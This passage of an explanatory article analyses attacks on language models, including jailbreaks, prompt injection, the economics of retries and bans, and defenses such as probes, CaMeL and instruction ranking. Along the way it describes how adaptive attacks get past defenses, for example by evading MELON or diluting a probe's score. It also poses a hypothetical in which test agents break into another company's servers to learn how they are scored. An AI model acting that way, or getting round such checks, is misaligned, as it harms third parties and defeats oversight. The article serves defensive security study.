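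Another objection is that researchers have simply moved from toy problems to studying real attackers, as Gilmer's group urged. Rando and colleagues accept that demonstrating an attack on a vaguely defined harm can be valuable if the danger is clear and immediate. For scientific understanding, they prefer narrower problems with formal definitions, because without such definitions nobody can tell whether defenses are improving.

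### Retries and reach

*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 120 studies of language models offered as services. It puts malicious users and malicious outsiders in separate classes without ranking them by strength. This is sensible because a user can keep trying, while an outsider can reach many people with one text.

Suppose a user's jailbreak works 1% of the time and the user tries it 200 times. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

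1 − (1 − 0.01)²⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Now suppose an outsider's web page works on only 0.1% of visiting agents, and 100,000 agents visit it. The expected number of victims is

100,000 × 0.001 = 100

The outsider gets these 100 victims without retrying or changing the text. Attacking through the web page therefore suits a thief who takes $3 at a time, while a spy who needs one particular answer would rather be the user.

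The 0.1% is an assumption, and it is low for current models facing skilled attacks. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces benchmark results in which a single attempt on Claude Opus 5, the most robust model tested, succeeded 0.2% of the time. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time on Muse Spark, the most robust model from another company, and 20% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, 20% within 15 attempts would mean about 1.5% per attempt, or 1,500 victims per 100,000 visits. But most web pages carry weaker attacks than those in the benchmark, and many agents that follow an injected instruction won't have anything worth stealing.

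The user's 87% chance of success assumes that attempts are independent, which is often false because some requests are much harder than others. Suppose that 90% of forbidden requests never get an answer, and each attempt at the other 10% has a 10% chance of getting one. The average success rate for a single attempt is still 1%. But after 200 attempts, the user's chance of success on a randomly chosen request is only about 10%, because almost all the requests that can succeed already have.

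Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found a similar effect in jailbreak data covering 159 harmful requests. For each request taken separately, the success rate rose with the number of attempts much as the independence formula predicts. The average over all requests rose more slowly because a few very resistant requests held it back. For most of the models, it roughly followed a power law:

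−log(average success rate after k attempts) ≈ a × k⁻ᵇ

Here a and b are constants that depend on the model. When the success rate is high, the left side is close to the share of requests that still fail. If b were 0.3, the attacker would need about ten times as many attempts to halve that share. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, was an exception because every request eventually succeeded against it and none were left to slow the average down.

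Researchers disagree about how attack success rises with the number of attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats each request's chance of success as unknown and estimates how it varies across requests. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) assumes a different spread of difficulty and disputes that success follows a clean power law. The disagreement matters to a developer that has tested 100 attempts per request and wants to predict the success rate at 10,000.

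Prompt injection tests show the same slowdown. In the Gray Swan benchmark of Claude Opus 4.5 that The Decoder reported, the success rate after 100 attempts was 63%, but it would have been 99% if the attempts were independent.

Retries also help only if they differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a test that sent the same text 100 times to a model whose settings removed nearly all randomness from its answers, so the attacker in effect made only one attempt. A person who reads each refusal and changes the approach can do better than the independence formula predicts, because the later attempts are better than the first.

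The outsider's average is 100 victims whether or not the visiting agents respond independently, but the spread around that average depends on whether they do. If the agents run many different models, the number of victims will probably be near 100. If they all run the same model and react identically, the page's attack will succeed against either all 100,000 or none.

### Which attackers small costs deter

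An attacker who wants money will stop when the expected profit per attempt is no longer positive:

expected profit = p × G − c − q × L

Here p is the chance of success, G the gain from a success, c the cost of an attempt, q the chance of getting caught and L the loss if that happens.

Spammers are very sensitive to c, the cost per message. With the assumed $100 order and 50% commission, the 2008 campaign earned $4 per million messages, so a charge of a thousandth of a cent per message would have made it unprofitable. The owner of the fake documentation site is harder to deter this way because agents come to the page and each visit costs the owner almost nothing.

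Criminals can buy jailbreaks instead of finding their own. Ryu and colleagues cite earlier research on jailbreaking as a service to cybercriminals. A seller can spread the cost of finding a method over many buyers, so when jailbreaks become harder to find, the price for each buyer rises by much less than the seller's costs.

Small costs hardly matter to a spy agency. Klein estimated that GTG-1002's campaign would otherwise have taken about ten people, whose salaries would far exceed the price of a few subscriptions. The risk of exposure might deter an agency more, especially if it could reveal other operations, but it didn't stop GTG-1002 from using a service whose developer could record everything the group did.

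Some attackers who act out of curiosity are easily discouraged, and others are not. Hundreds of Twitter users played with the remote-jobs bot because it took a few seconds, and many would probably not have bothered if they had needed to register first. Participants in Anthropic's public demonstration spent roughly 11 hours each on average, by the company's estimate, and the first of them started before there was a prize.

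A harder target can be more attractive to people who want prestige. Breaking a weak chatbot brings little recognition, but Aim Security's researchers spent about three months on Copilot and became known for it. Stronger defenses may therefore deter casual pranksters but still attract skilled researchers, who are also the people most likely to report what they find.

Authors who hide requests for praise in their papers want prestige too, but they have something to lose. Suppose a paper has a 25% chance of acceptance, and hidden text would raise that to 27%. If the conference rejects every paper where it finds such text, a detection rate of about 7.4% cancels the gain, because 27% × (1 − 0.074) is 25%. These figures are assumptions, but an author with a reasonable paper has little to gain from cheating even if the conference catches few cheats. Someone who expects a rejection anyway has less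 to lose, unless the conference also bans or publicly names offenders.

### One weakness or separate problems

Some researchers trace jailbreaks and prompt injections to the same flaw. Zhou and colleagues describe three sources of text in a model's input, in descending order of authority: the deployer, the user and third parties. Current models don't enforce the boundaries between these sources, so a user can override the deployer (a jailbreak) and a third party can pose as the user (a prompt injection).

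In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks developers may never fully prevent prompt injection.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) looked inside models for the flaw that prompt injection exploits. They trained simple classifiers to recognize how each source label affected a model's internal activations, using the same passages under different labels. Then they tested text that sounded like a user but was labeled as a tool's output, as an instruction in a fetched web page would be. In four models, the classifiers still gave a 76–88% probability that the text came from the user. The models' internal representation of the source evidently depended more on how the text sounded than on its label.

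The confusion also predicted which attacks would work. Ye and colleagues sorted 626 jailbreak attempts by how strongly the model treated the attacker's text as its own reasoning. The attacks succeeded 9% of the time in the group with the least confusion and 90% in the group with the most. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the success rate rose from 2% to 70% as the model more strongly treated the planted command as the user's. The researchers varied the wording around the command but kept the command itself the same, which makes it more likely that the confusion caused the difference.

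A shared weakness would explain why techniques transfer so easily between jailbreaks and prompt injection. *SoK* (2026), a catalog of prompt injection methods, leaves out collections of harmful requests but includes several constructions from jailbreak research because they also appear in injections.

This explanation doesn't cover every jailbreak, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. They studied only jailbreaks in which the user's text imitates a more trusted source. GTG-1002 told Claude a false story about who it was and why it wanted the work done, and Claude could have known that the story came from the user and still believed it. The explanation fits ordinary evasion even less well, since a spam filter that adds up word weights has no instructions to confuse with data. The only thing all three kinds of attack share is that somebody found an input the system handles wrongly.

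The argument for treating jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections as separate problems starts with who has the authority to give instructions. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) points out that in a jailbreak or a direct prompt injection, the request comes from an authenticated user. The system has identified the source correctly and should refuse because of what the user wants. In an indirect injection, the source has no right to give instructions, so the request is illegitimate even if it is harmless.

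*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) draws a similar distinction between the two attacks that users carry out. A company's chatbot shouldn't reveal its pricing algorithm to a customer but might properly reveal it to an internal auditor, whereas it shouldn't help anyone make a biological weapon. A model that reliably refuses to help with weapons may therefore still reveal the algorithm to a customer.

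*SoK* adds that an injection needs a trusted instruction to override. The catalog therefore counts the story about a grandmother and napalm as only a jailbreak if somebody sends it to a model that has no deployer's instructions. But some of the attacks Ye's group tested also work without such instructions, because they imitate the model's own reasoning. The two papers disagree partly because *SoK* focuses on which instruction the attacker overrode, while Ye's group focuses on which source the attacker imitated.

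Test results also suggest that progress on one problem may not carry over to another. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that about 0.05% of direct attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's tests, compared with an average of 3.77% of indirect ones. OpenAI used different test environments, so some of this 75-fold difference may come from the tests and not the model.

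*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) treats prompt injection and jailbreaking as successive steps of one attack. An injection gets the attacker's text into the model's input, and a jailbreak then frees the model from its restrictions. This account works well for attacks in which the planted text contains a jailbreak, but it fits EchoLeak less well because the outside attacker did not need to overcome refusal training.

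One can test these views by imagining that a developer has completely fixed one problem. If a model always correctly identified the source of each piece of text and gave outsiders no authority, EchoLeak's email would have failed. GTG-1002's false story could still have worked, and so could a web page that misinforms an agent without giving it orders. If a model instead never produced anything its developer had forbidden, the jailbreaks would disappear, but Copilot would still have leaked the files. Neither change would affect a mail filter. The shared weakness is worth fixing, but the developer would still have to deal with dishonest users and false information.

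### Attacks without a hostile input

The four questions assume that somebody writes a hostile input, but harm can occur without one. Zhou and colleagues include the service provider among their attackers, for instance one that charges for one model and secretly runs another. Such a provider defrauds customers whose inputs are harmless.

A system could also cause harm without a human attacker. For example, a company might test its own agents on hacking tasks, and the agents might break into another company's servers to find out how the test scores them.

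The agents work for the company that runs the test, and the other company bears the harm, but there is no good answer to who prompted the break-in or who gains from it. The staff set a task without asking for the break-in, and no outsider planted instructions. If the agents can exchange messages, some may act on text that others wrote, but no person stands to gain from the break-in.

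## Which defenses work against which adversary

The attack determines whom a defender can trust. A mail provider can trust the mailbox owner, whose reports of missed spam help retrain the filter. A developer facing a jailbreak can't trust the user, so it needs controls the user can't switch off, such as filters on its own servers and the power to close accounts. When an outsider hijacks an agent, the developer can trust the user, who knows what the agent should be doing. Many defenses against prompt injection work only if the user is honest.

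### Refusing and screening requests

Refusal training is the most direct defense against a hostile user. Kramár and colleagues consider current methods too weak to prevent misuse on their own, so Google DeepMind also monitors requests to Gemini. Having a second, equally capable language model read every request could double the cost. They therefore start with a cheap probe of the model's internal activations, like Anthropic's, and use two thresholds:

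- If the score is at or below the lower threshold, the request passes.
- If it is between the two, a language model decides.
- If it is at or above the upper threshold, the system flags the request.

The phishing detector that sent doubtful pages to human analysts worked similarly. In DeepMind's tests, the combination made fewer errors than the language model alone and cost about a fiftieth as much, although the error bars were wide.

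A hostile user can try to hide a request in a very long document. Suppose a probe gives each token a score, averages the scores and treats a positive average as harmful. If 20 harmful tokens score 5 each and 20 harmless tokens score −1 each, the average is +2 and the probe flags the request. With 9,980 harmless tokens instead of 20, the average falls to about −0.99 and the request passes. One of DeepMind's new probes uses the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average, so harmless text can't dilute the harmful part.

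### What a ban changes

Screening alone lets a user keep trying. A user whose jailbreak works 1% of the time has an 87% chance of at least one success in 200 independent attempts. Now suppose that each failed attempt has a 10% chance of getting the account banned. An attempt then succeeds 1% of the time, leads to a ban 9.9% of the time and otherwise leaves the user free to try again. The chance of a success before the ban is

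0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.10) = 0.01 ÷ 0.109 ≈ 9%

With ten accounts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.0917)¹⁰ ≈ 62%

About 21 accounts would bring it back to 87%. A ban is therefore only as strong as the obstacles to opening another account.

Identity checks make it more expensive to open many accounts. If each account requires a new phone number and a convincing document, at an assumed cost of $50 per account, 21 accounts cost $1,050. That would deter most pranksters but not a spy agency. Attackers with stolen API keys avoid the check.

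Bans work better against an attacker who needs several answers. An attacker who needs five answers and has to find a new jailbreak for each will use up about 50 accounts on average. An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can reuse it for the remaining questions, which removes much of this protection.

Honest users can lose their accounts too. Suppose one in 200 of a security tester's legitimate requests looks like a failed attack, and each of those has a 10% chance of leading the developer to ban the account. A tester who sends 1,000 requests then has about a 39% chance of being banned.

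### Vetted access and its limits

Developers can reduce this problem by checking who a customer is and why they need a risky capability, then relaxing the safeguards for those they approve, as Anthropic's verification program does for dual-use security work. But vetting shuts out some honest people, such as independent researchers with no employer to vouch for them, and it makes approved accounts more valuable to steal.

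A client can approve security testing within set limits. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) proposes turning a tester's agreement with a client into rules that software enforces on every action of the tester's agent. In the paper's example, the agent may test subdomains of one website using only two kinds of read request, up to 10,000 requests in total, and may report only to the tester's dashboard.

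The website then redirects the agent to another company's domain, and a page contains a hidden instruction to send the findings to a stranger. The software blocks both requests because their destinations are outside the agreed scope. This check doesn't depend on why the agent made the requests, so it works even if an outsider has taken over the model. The researchers prove that their guarantee covers every modeled action that passes through the software, but it doesn't cover information hidden inside a permitted request.

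The rules also work only if whoever writes them is honest. A spy who set up the agent could list the victim's website as the one to test. To stop the spy, somebody else, such as the developer, would have to confirm that the website's owner had agreed to the test.

### Why open weights escape these controls

Someone who downloads a model's weights and runs the model on their own computer has no account to lose and passes no identity check, and the developer can't see their requests. They can leave out any filters the developer supplies. Refusal training comes with the weights, but a user with enough skill can remove it by retraining the model. In the ban calculation, the chance of a ban drops to zero, so the formula gives 0.01 ÷ 0.01 = 1. A user who keeps trying a request with a fixed 1% chance per attempt is therefore certain to succeed eventually.

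The developer also can't take back a model that people have copied, so its main decision comes before release. Even a developer that never publishes its weights can't stop a banned user from switching to somebody else's open model, though that user loses whatever advantage the hosted model had.

Open weights are less of a problem when the attacker is an outsider, because the person running the model has no reason to remove its defenses against hostile emails. But the outsider can download the same model and use its gradients to develop attacks.

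### Asking the user to confirm

Microsoft advises designers to assume that an injection can make an agent do anything its user could ask it to do. One remedy is to require the user's confirmation before the agent sends a file or spends money, since an honest user usually knows whether they wanted to pay a stranger.

Users may well approve an attacker's request out of habit, because almost every request for confirmation is legitimate. If an agent asks 40 times a day and one request in 10,000 comes from an attack, the user will see one hostile request about every 250 working days, after approving thousands of harmless ones. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, call this approval fatigue. They add that asking for confirmation lets the attacker target the user's judgment. An attacker who can get an agent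 to treat a payment as part of the task may be able to persuade its user too.

Confirmation prompts should work better when they are rare and show exactly what will happen, including the recipient's full address. Ordinary code should trigger them, because an injection may persuade the model not to ask.

### Least privilege and the Rule of Two

The principle of least privilege, which security engineers have followed since the 1970s, is to give a program only the permissions its task requires. An agent that only summarizes email doesn't need permission to send any. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, recommends a paper by 11 researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and other organizations. The paper takes this approach, with designs that deliberately prevent an agent from carrying out arbitrary tasks.

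Permissions can also change with each request. Progent checks every tool call against rules for the current task, such as who may receive a payment. Its developers tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks in which some of the text an agent reads contains injections. According to Narisetty's group, Progent's developers reported that it cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%.

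A language model writes Progent's rules, so an attacker may be able to influence them. Narisetty and colleagues wrote injections that presented the malicious action as a harmless step the user had already authorized, hoping the model would loosen the rules. With a small open model as the agent, standard injections succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. The disguised injections succeeded 2.6% of the time with Progent. The researchers suspect the disguise also made the agent less likely to obey, so the low figure may reflect a weak attack. They work for LaunchSafe, which builds similar tools, and their results have not been peer-reviewed.

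In that test, Progent also lowered the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent with other models and found that it lowered task completion by at most seven percentage points when nobody was attacking. The weak agent probably explains part of the difference.

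Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", which Willison covered on his blog in November 2025, is a simpler way to decide on permissions. Unless a person supervises it, an agent may do at most two of these three things in one session:

- Read text from untrusted sources
- Use private data or sensitive systems
- Change something or communicate with the outside world

Copilot did all three in EchoLeak, and taking away any one of them would have stopped that attack.

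An agent that follows the rule can still do damage. If it reads web pages and posts on a company's social media account, an outsider may get it to post something embarrassing, even if the agent never touches private data. Many people also want an assistant that does all three things, and the rule then calls for a human supervisor, who may tire of approving requests.

### Training a model to rank instructions by source

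OpenAI's "instruction hierarchy" trains a model to prioritize instructions from more trusted sources over those from less trusted ones. StruQ and SecAlign apply a similar idea to separate a user's instructions from outside data. Pandya and colleagues explain that both reserve special markers for the two kinds of text. A filter removes copies of these markers from incoming text so that an outsider can't forge them. StruQ trains a model on examples in which the data contains an instruction and the correct answer ignores it. SecAlign instead trains the model to prefer an answer that follows the trusted instruction over one that follows the planted instruction.

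Training a model to consider who wrote an instruction addresses the cause of injection more directly than refusal training does. It may also help when customers try to override a deployer's instructions. It does little against a user who lies about their reasons.

Training makes a model more likely to follow the ranking but can't guarantee it. The white-box attack by Pandya's group succeeded up to 80% of the time against StruQ and SecAlign when the attacker could add more text. The group couldn't test OpenAI's version because it is closed, but says that version works on the same principles. Narisetty's group cites earlier research in which known attacks, not adapted to the defense, succeeded against GPT-4o-mini's instruction hierarchy 68% and 75% of the time on two benchmarks.

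### Twelve defenses against attackers who adapt

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations published *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), the broadest test of such defenses up to then. It covered 12 defenses, two against jailbreaks and ten against prompt injection. For most of them, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defense and got past most of the defenses more than 90% of the time.

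Their main attack on agents was an automated search. One language model wrote candidate injections, the researchers ran each one on the defended agent, and another model scored the result from 1 to 10. The first model then revised the most promising candidates, with up to 800 attempts per scenario. The table shows some of the results on AgentDojo, where an attack counts as successful if the search found at least one working injection for the scenario.

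| Defense | How it works | Attack success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Attack success, GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed without attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Marks text by where it came from | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | Filters suspicious text | 94% | 75% | 72% |
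| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| MELON | Runs the agent a second time with a different request | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The choice of model often mattered more than the choice of defense. GPT-5 Mini with no added defense resisted more attacks than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with four of the five defenses. PIGuard protected Gemini best, but it also made Gemini fail almost half the tasks it could otherwise complete.

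The MELON defense runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with an instruction to summarize the same material. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the outside text probably caused it. An adaptive attacker who knows this can write an injection that takes effect only when the agent isn't summarizing. On Llama 3.3 70B, this knowledge raised the attack's success rate from 76% to 95%.

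The two jailbreak defenses did no better. Attacks succeeded 96% to 98% of the time against the one that adds an optimized safety instruction to the prompt, and every time against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist harmful requests.

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people tried to write injections and together beat all 40 challenges. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favors the people, since there were many of them and the search ran only once per scenario. The best single participant who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

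These results show that a defense's low score against old attacks is weak evidence of how it will perform against an attacker who studies it. The search received detailed feedback, including the filters' confidence scores, that an outsider without a practice copy wouldn't see, so the results don't mean that a single hostile email has a 90% chance of working. The researchers tested whether each defense could be broken, not how many resources that would take, and they still think filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

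The study also didn't test several kinds of defense. The researchers didn't measure the effect of bans, because their attackers had no accounts that could be banned. They also left out systems that plan an agent's actions before it reads any outside text, because the attacks would have been certain to fail in most of the scenarios. They note that such systems suit only a limited set of tasks.

### Retests in 2026

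Ma's group tested ten defenses against a weaker and perhaps more realistic attacker, who could see only whether an injection succeeded and had six rounds to improve it. The same injected text also had to work for different user requests. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, this attacker raised the success rate against PIGuard from 0% to 28.0%, and against another filter, DataFilter, from 12.6% to 33.4%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate against PIGuard reached only 4.6%.

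The attack's success rate depended heavily on the user's request. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user specified the whole task, such as changing an address to one given in the request. It succeeded 54.2% of the time when the user asked the agent to take its instructions from outside text, such as by doing everything on an online to-do list. An injection on such a list can look like one more item, so the filter has little to detect.

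Other retests also show that tests with fixed attacks overstate how well defenses work. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the best fixed attack on each defense with the best adaptive one. On a small open model, the average attack success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones.

Newer models are more resistant but still not safe. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which the attacker also used. The defending model resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries, but only 66% at the maximum number of queries.

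A failed attack is weak evidence that a defense works. *RAISED* (2026) tests its training-based defense and other defenses against an automated adaptive attack. In most cases the attack never succeeded, so it had no successes to learn from. The paper does not count these failures as evidence of robustness and leaves the question open.

Deployers can defend a system better when they know exactly what they need to protect. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports on nine setups in which a model held secrets. Every setup that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that did not fail used the application's code to check each answer before the user saw it, and it leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. A car dealer could have its code reject any price that isn't on its list. Such a check works only if a program can recognize the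 forbidden output, which is easy for a password or a price but hard for dangerous advice.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the text

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL. CaMeL builds on a design from Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), in which one model has the tools and another reads the untrusted text. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison wrote that he had seen "alarmingly little progress" on prompt injection until CaMeL.

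Suppose an employee asks an assistant to send the sales figures to the address in the latest email about the quarterly report. CaMeL would handle this as follows:

1. A "privileged" model reads the employee's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the address, gets the figures and sends them.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes all the tool calls.
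3. The interpreter gives the email to a "quarantined" model, which has no tools. This model returns the address.
4. The interpreter labels each piece of data with its source and with the people who may read it. In this case, only the sales department may read the figures.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks these labels against the company's policies. As TechSpot explains, it can then block the action or ask the user to confirm it.

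If the email also contains an order to delete the inbox, the order has no effect, because the privileged model never receives it, the quarantined model can't delete anything, and the program has no deletion step.

The plan alone doesn't stop every attack, however. An outsider could send an email about the quarterly report that contains the outsider's own address. The program would run exactly as written, and the quarantined model would correctly return that address. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that Willison's design protects the plan but not the data that flows through it, a gap that CaMeL closes with its labels. In a simple form, the policy lets the assistant send a document d to a recipient r only if

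r ∈ readers(d)

The outsider isn't among the permitted readers, so the interpreter stops the message. If the assistant combines two documents, only people who may read both can receive the result:

readers(d₁ + d₂) = readers(d₁) ∩ readers(d₂)

CaMeL lets the assistant use a private file and a stranger's email together, but checks what leaves the system. The strict rule that would have stopped EchoLeak forbids that combination.

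### How well CaMeL works and what it can't stop

According to Narisetty's group, CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and blocked every injection of the kind it is meant to stop. It used almost three times as many tokens as the undefended agent. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective overall of the ten defenses they tested, but it reduced the agent's usefulness more than any other defense on four of their five models. The original result, which showed a smaller loss, used o3, a more capable OpenAI model than most of those Ma's group used. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that the loss of usefulness will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

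Ma's attacker mainly reworded its injections, which doesn't help against a system that tracks where data comes from. A stronger test would look for mistakes in the policies or for indirect ways to leak data. CaMeL's developers found two such leaks. If a program visits a public web page only when a salary is above a certain amount, whoever runs the page can learn something about the salary from the visit. An attacker can also cause an error that depends on private data and see whether the program stops.

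CaMeL controls actions, so it doesn't prevent an injection from corrupting text. If a user asks for a summary of a hostile email, the quarantined model may write a false summary, and the user may act on it. CaMeL's developers explicitly treat this problem as out of scope.

A defense that keeps outside text away from the privileged model also has trouble when that text has to determine the action. For example, the privileged model can't plan how to complete the items on an online to-do list without reading them. Narisetty's group considers such tasks the deepest open problem for defenses of this kind. Asking the user to approve each action would help, but it would also bring back approval fatigue.

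CaMeL trusts the user's request. If a user pastes in text from a malicious website, the system may treat that text as the user's own instruction. If the user is a spy, the privileged model will plan the spy's task unless its refusal training stops it.

### Deployments and successors

On 20 May 2026, Microsoft added a related system called FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. FIDES labels every piece of content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, and the labels follow the content through each tool call (Microsoft, *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026). Microsoft says most agents in use still rely on a warning in their instructions or a handwritten list of permitted actions. The release makes the stronger method available to developers but doesn't show how many have adopted it.

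Labels protect a user only if the labels are correct. Narisetty's group points out that the deployed version of FIDES treats content as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. Treating unlabeled content as untrusted would be safer, but the agent would then refuse more legitimate actions.

ROPE, another 2026 system, lets an agent use a sensitive value, such as a payee, only if the value can be traced to the user. In tests by Ma's group, attacks on ROPE succeeded at most 11% of the time for any type of request, and ROPE reduced usefulness by at most seven points. Ma also led the work on ROPE, so an independent test would be more convincing.

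Other researchers are extending CaMeL. *CaMeLoT* adds formal rules about the order of events, so software can check a plan before it runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* addresses multi-agent systems, where an injection that one agent reads in a database can reach another agent in a message.

### Matching the defense to the adversary

Asking the user to confirm an action can stop an outsider who has hijacked the assistant, but not a malicious user. If a hijacked assistant is about to send a salary file to a stranger, its user has good reason to refuse. In the espionage campaign run through Claude, however, the users were the attackers and already approved the main steps themselves, so an extra confirmation request would have gone to the people who wanted the action carried out.

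Measures against hostile users can backfire when the attacker is an outsider. If an outsider hijacks a user's agent and uses it to attack other companies, the developer sees the attack coming from that user's account and may ban the user. Giving approved testers a model with fewer safeguards can increase the harm, because an outsider who hijacks a tester's agent gets the use of that model.

The table covers spammers and phishers, users who jailbreak a hosted model, and outsiders who inject instructions into an agent.

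| Defense | Spammer or phisher | Hostile user | Outsider injecting instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Irrelevant, since a filter only sorts messages | Helps, but persistent users get past it | Helps only if the request is forbidden to everyone |
| Screening | Helps, especially with regular retraining | Helps, at some cost to honest users | Helps against crude attacks, but can block useful text |
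| Bans and identity checks | Help if the attacker needs an account to send | Help if new accounts are hard to get | Mostly irrelevant, and backfire if the victim gets banned |
| Vetted access | Irrelevant | Helps if the checks are sound | Backfires if the outsider hijacks an approved user's agent |
| User confirmation | Helps a little, as a warning on doubtful messages | Irrelevant, since the attacker gives the approval | Helps until the user stops reading the requests |
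| Least privilege and the Rule of Two | Mostly irrelevant | Help if the user can't change the permissions | Help by limiting the damage |
| Ranking instructions by source | Irrelevant | Helps a deployer whose instructions a customer tries to override | Helps, but adaptive attacks get past it |
| CaMeL and similar systems | Irrelevant | Mostly irrelevant, since they trust the user's request | Help against unauthorized actions, but not false summaries |
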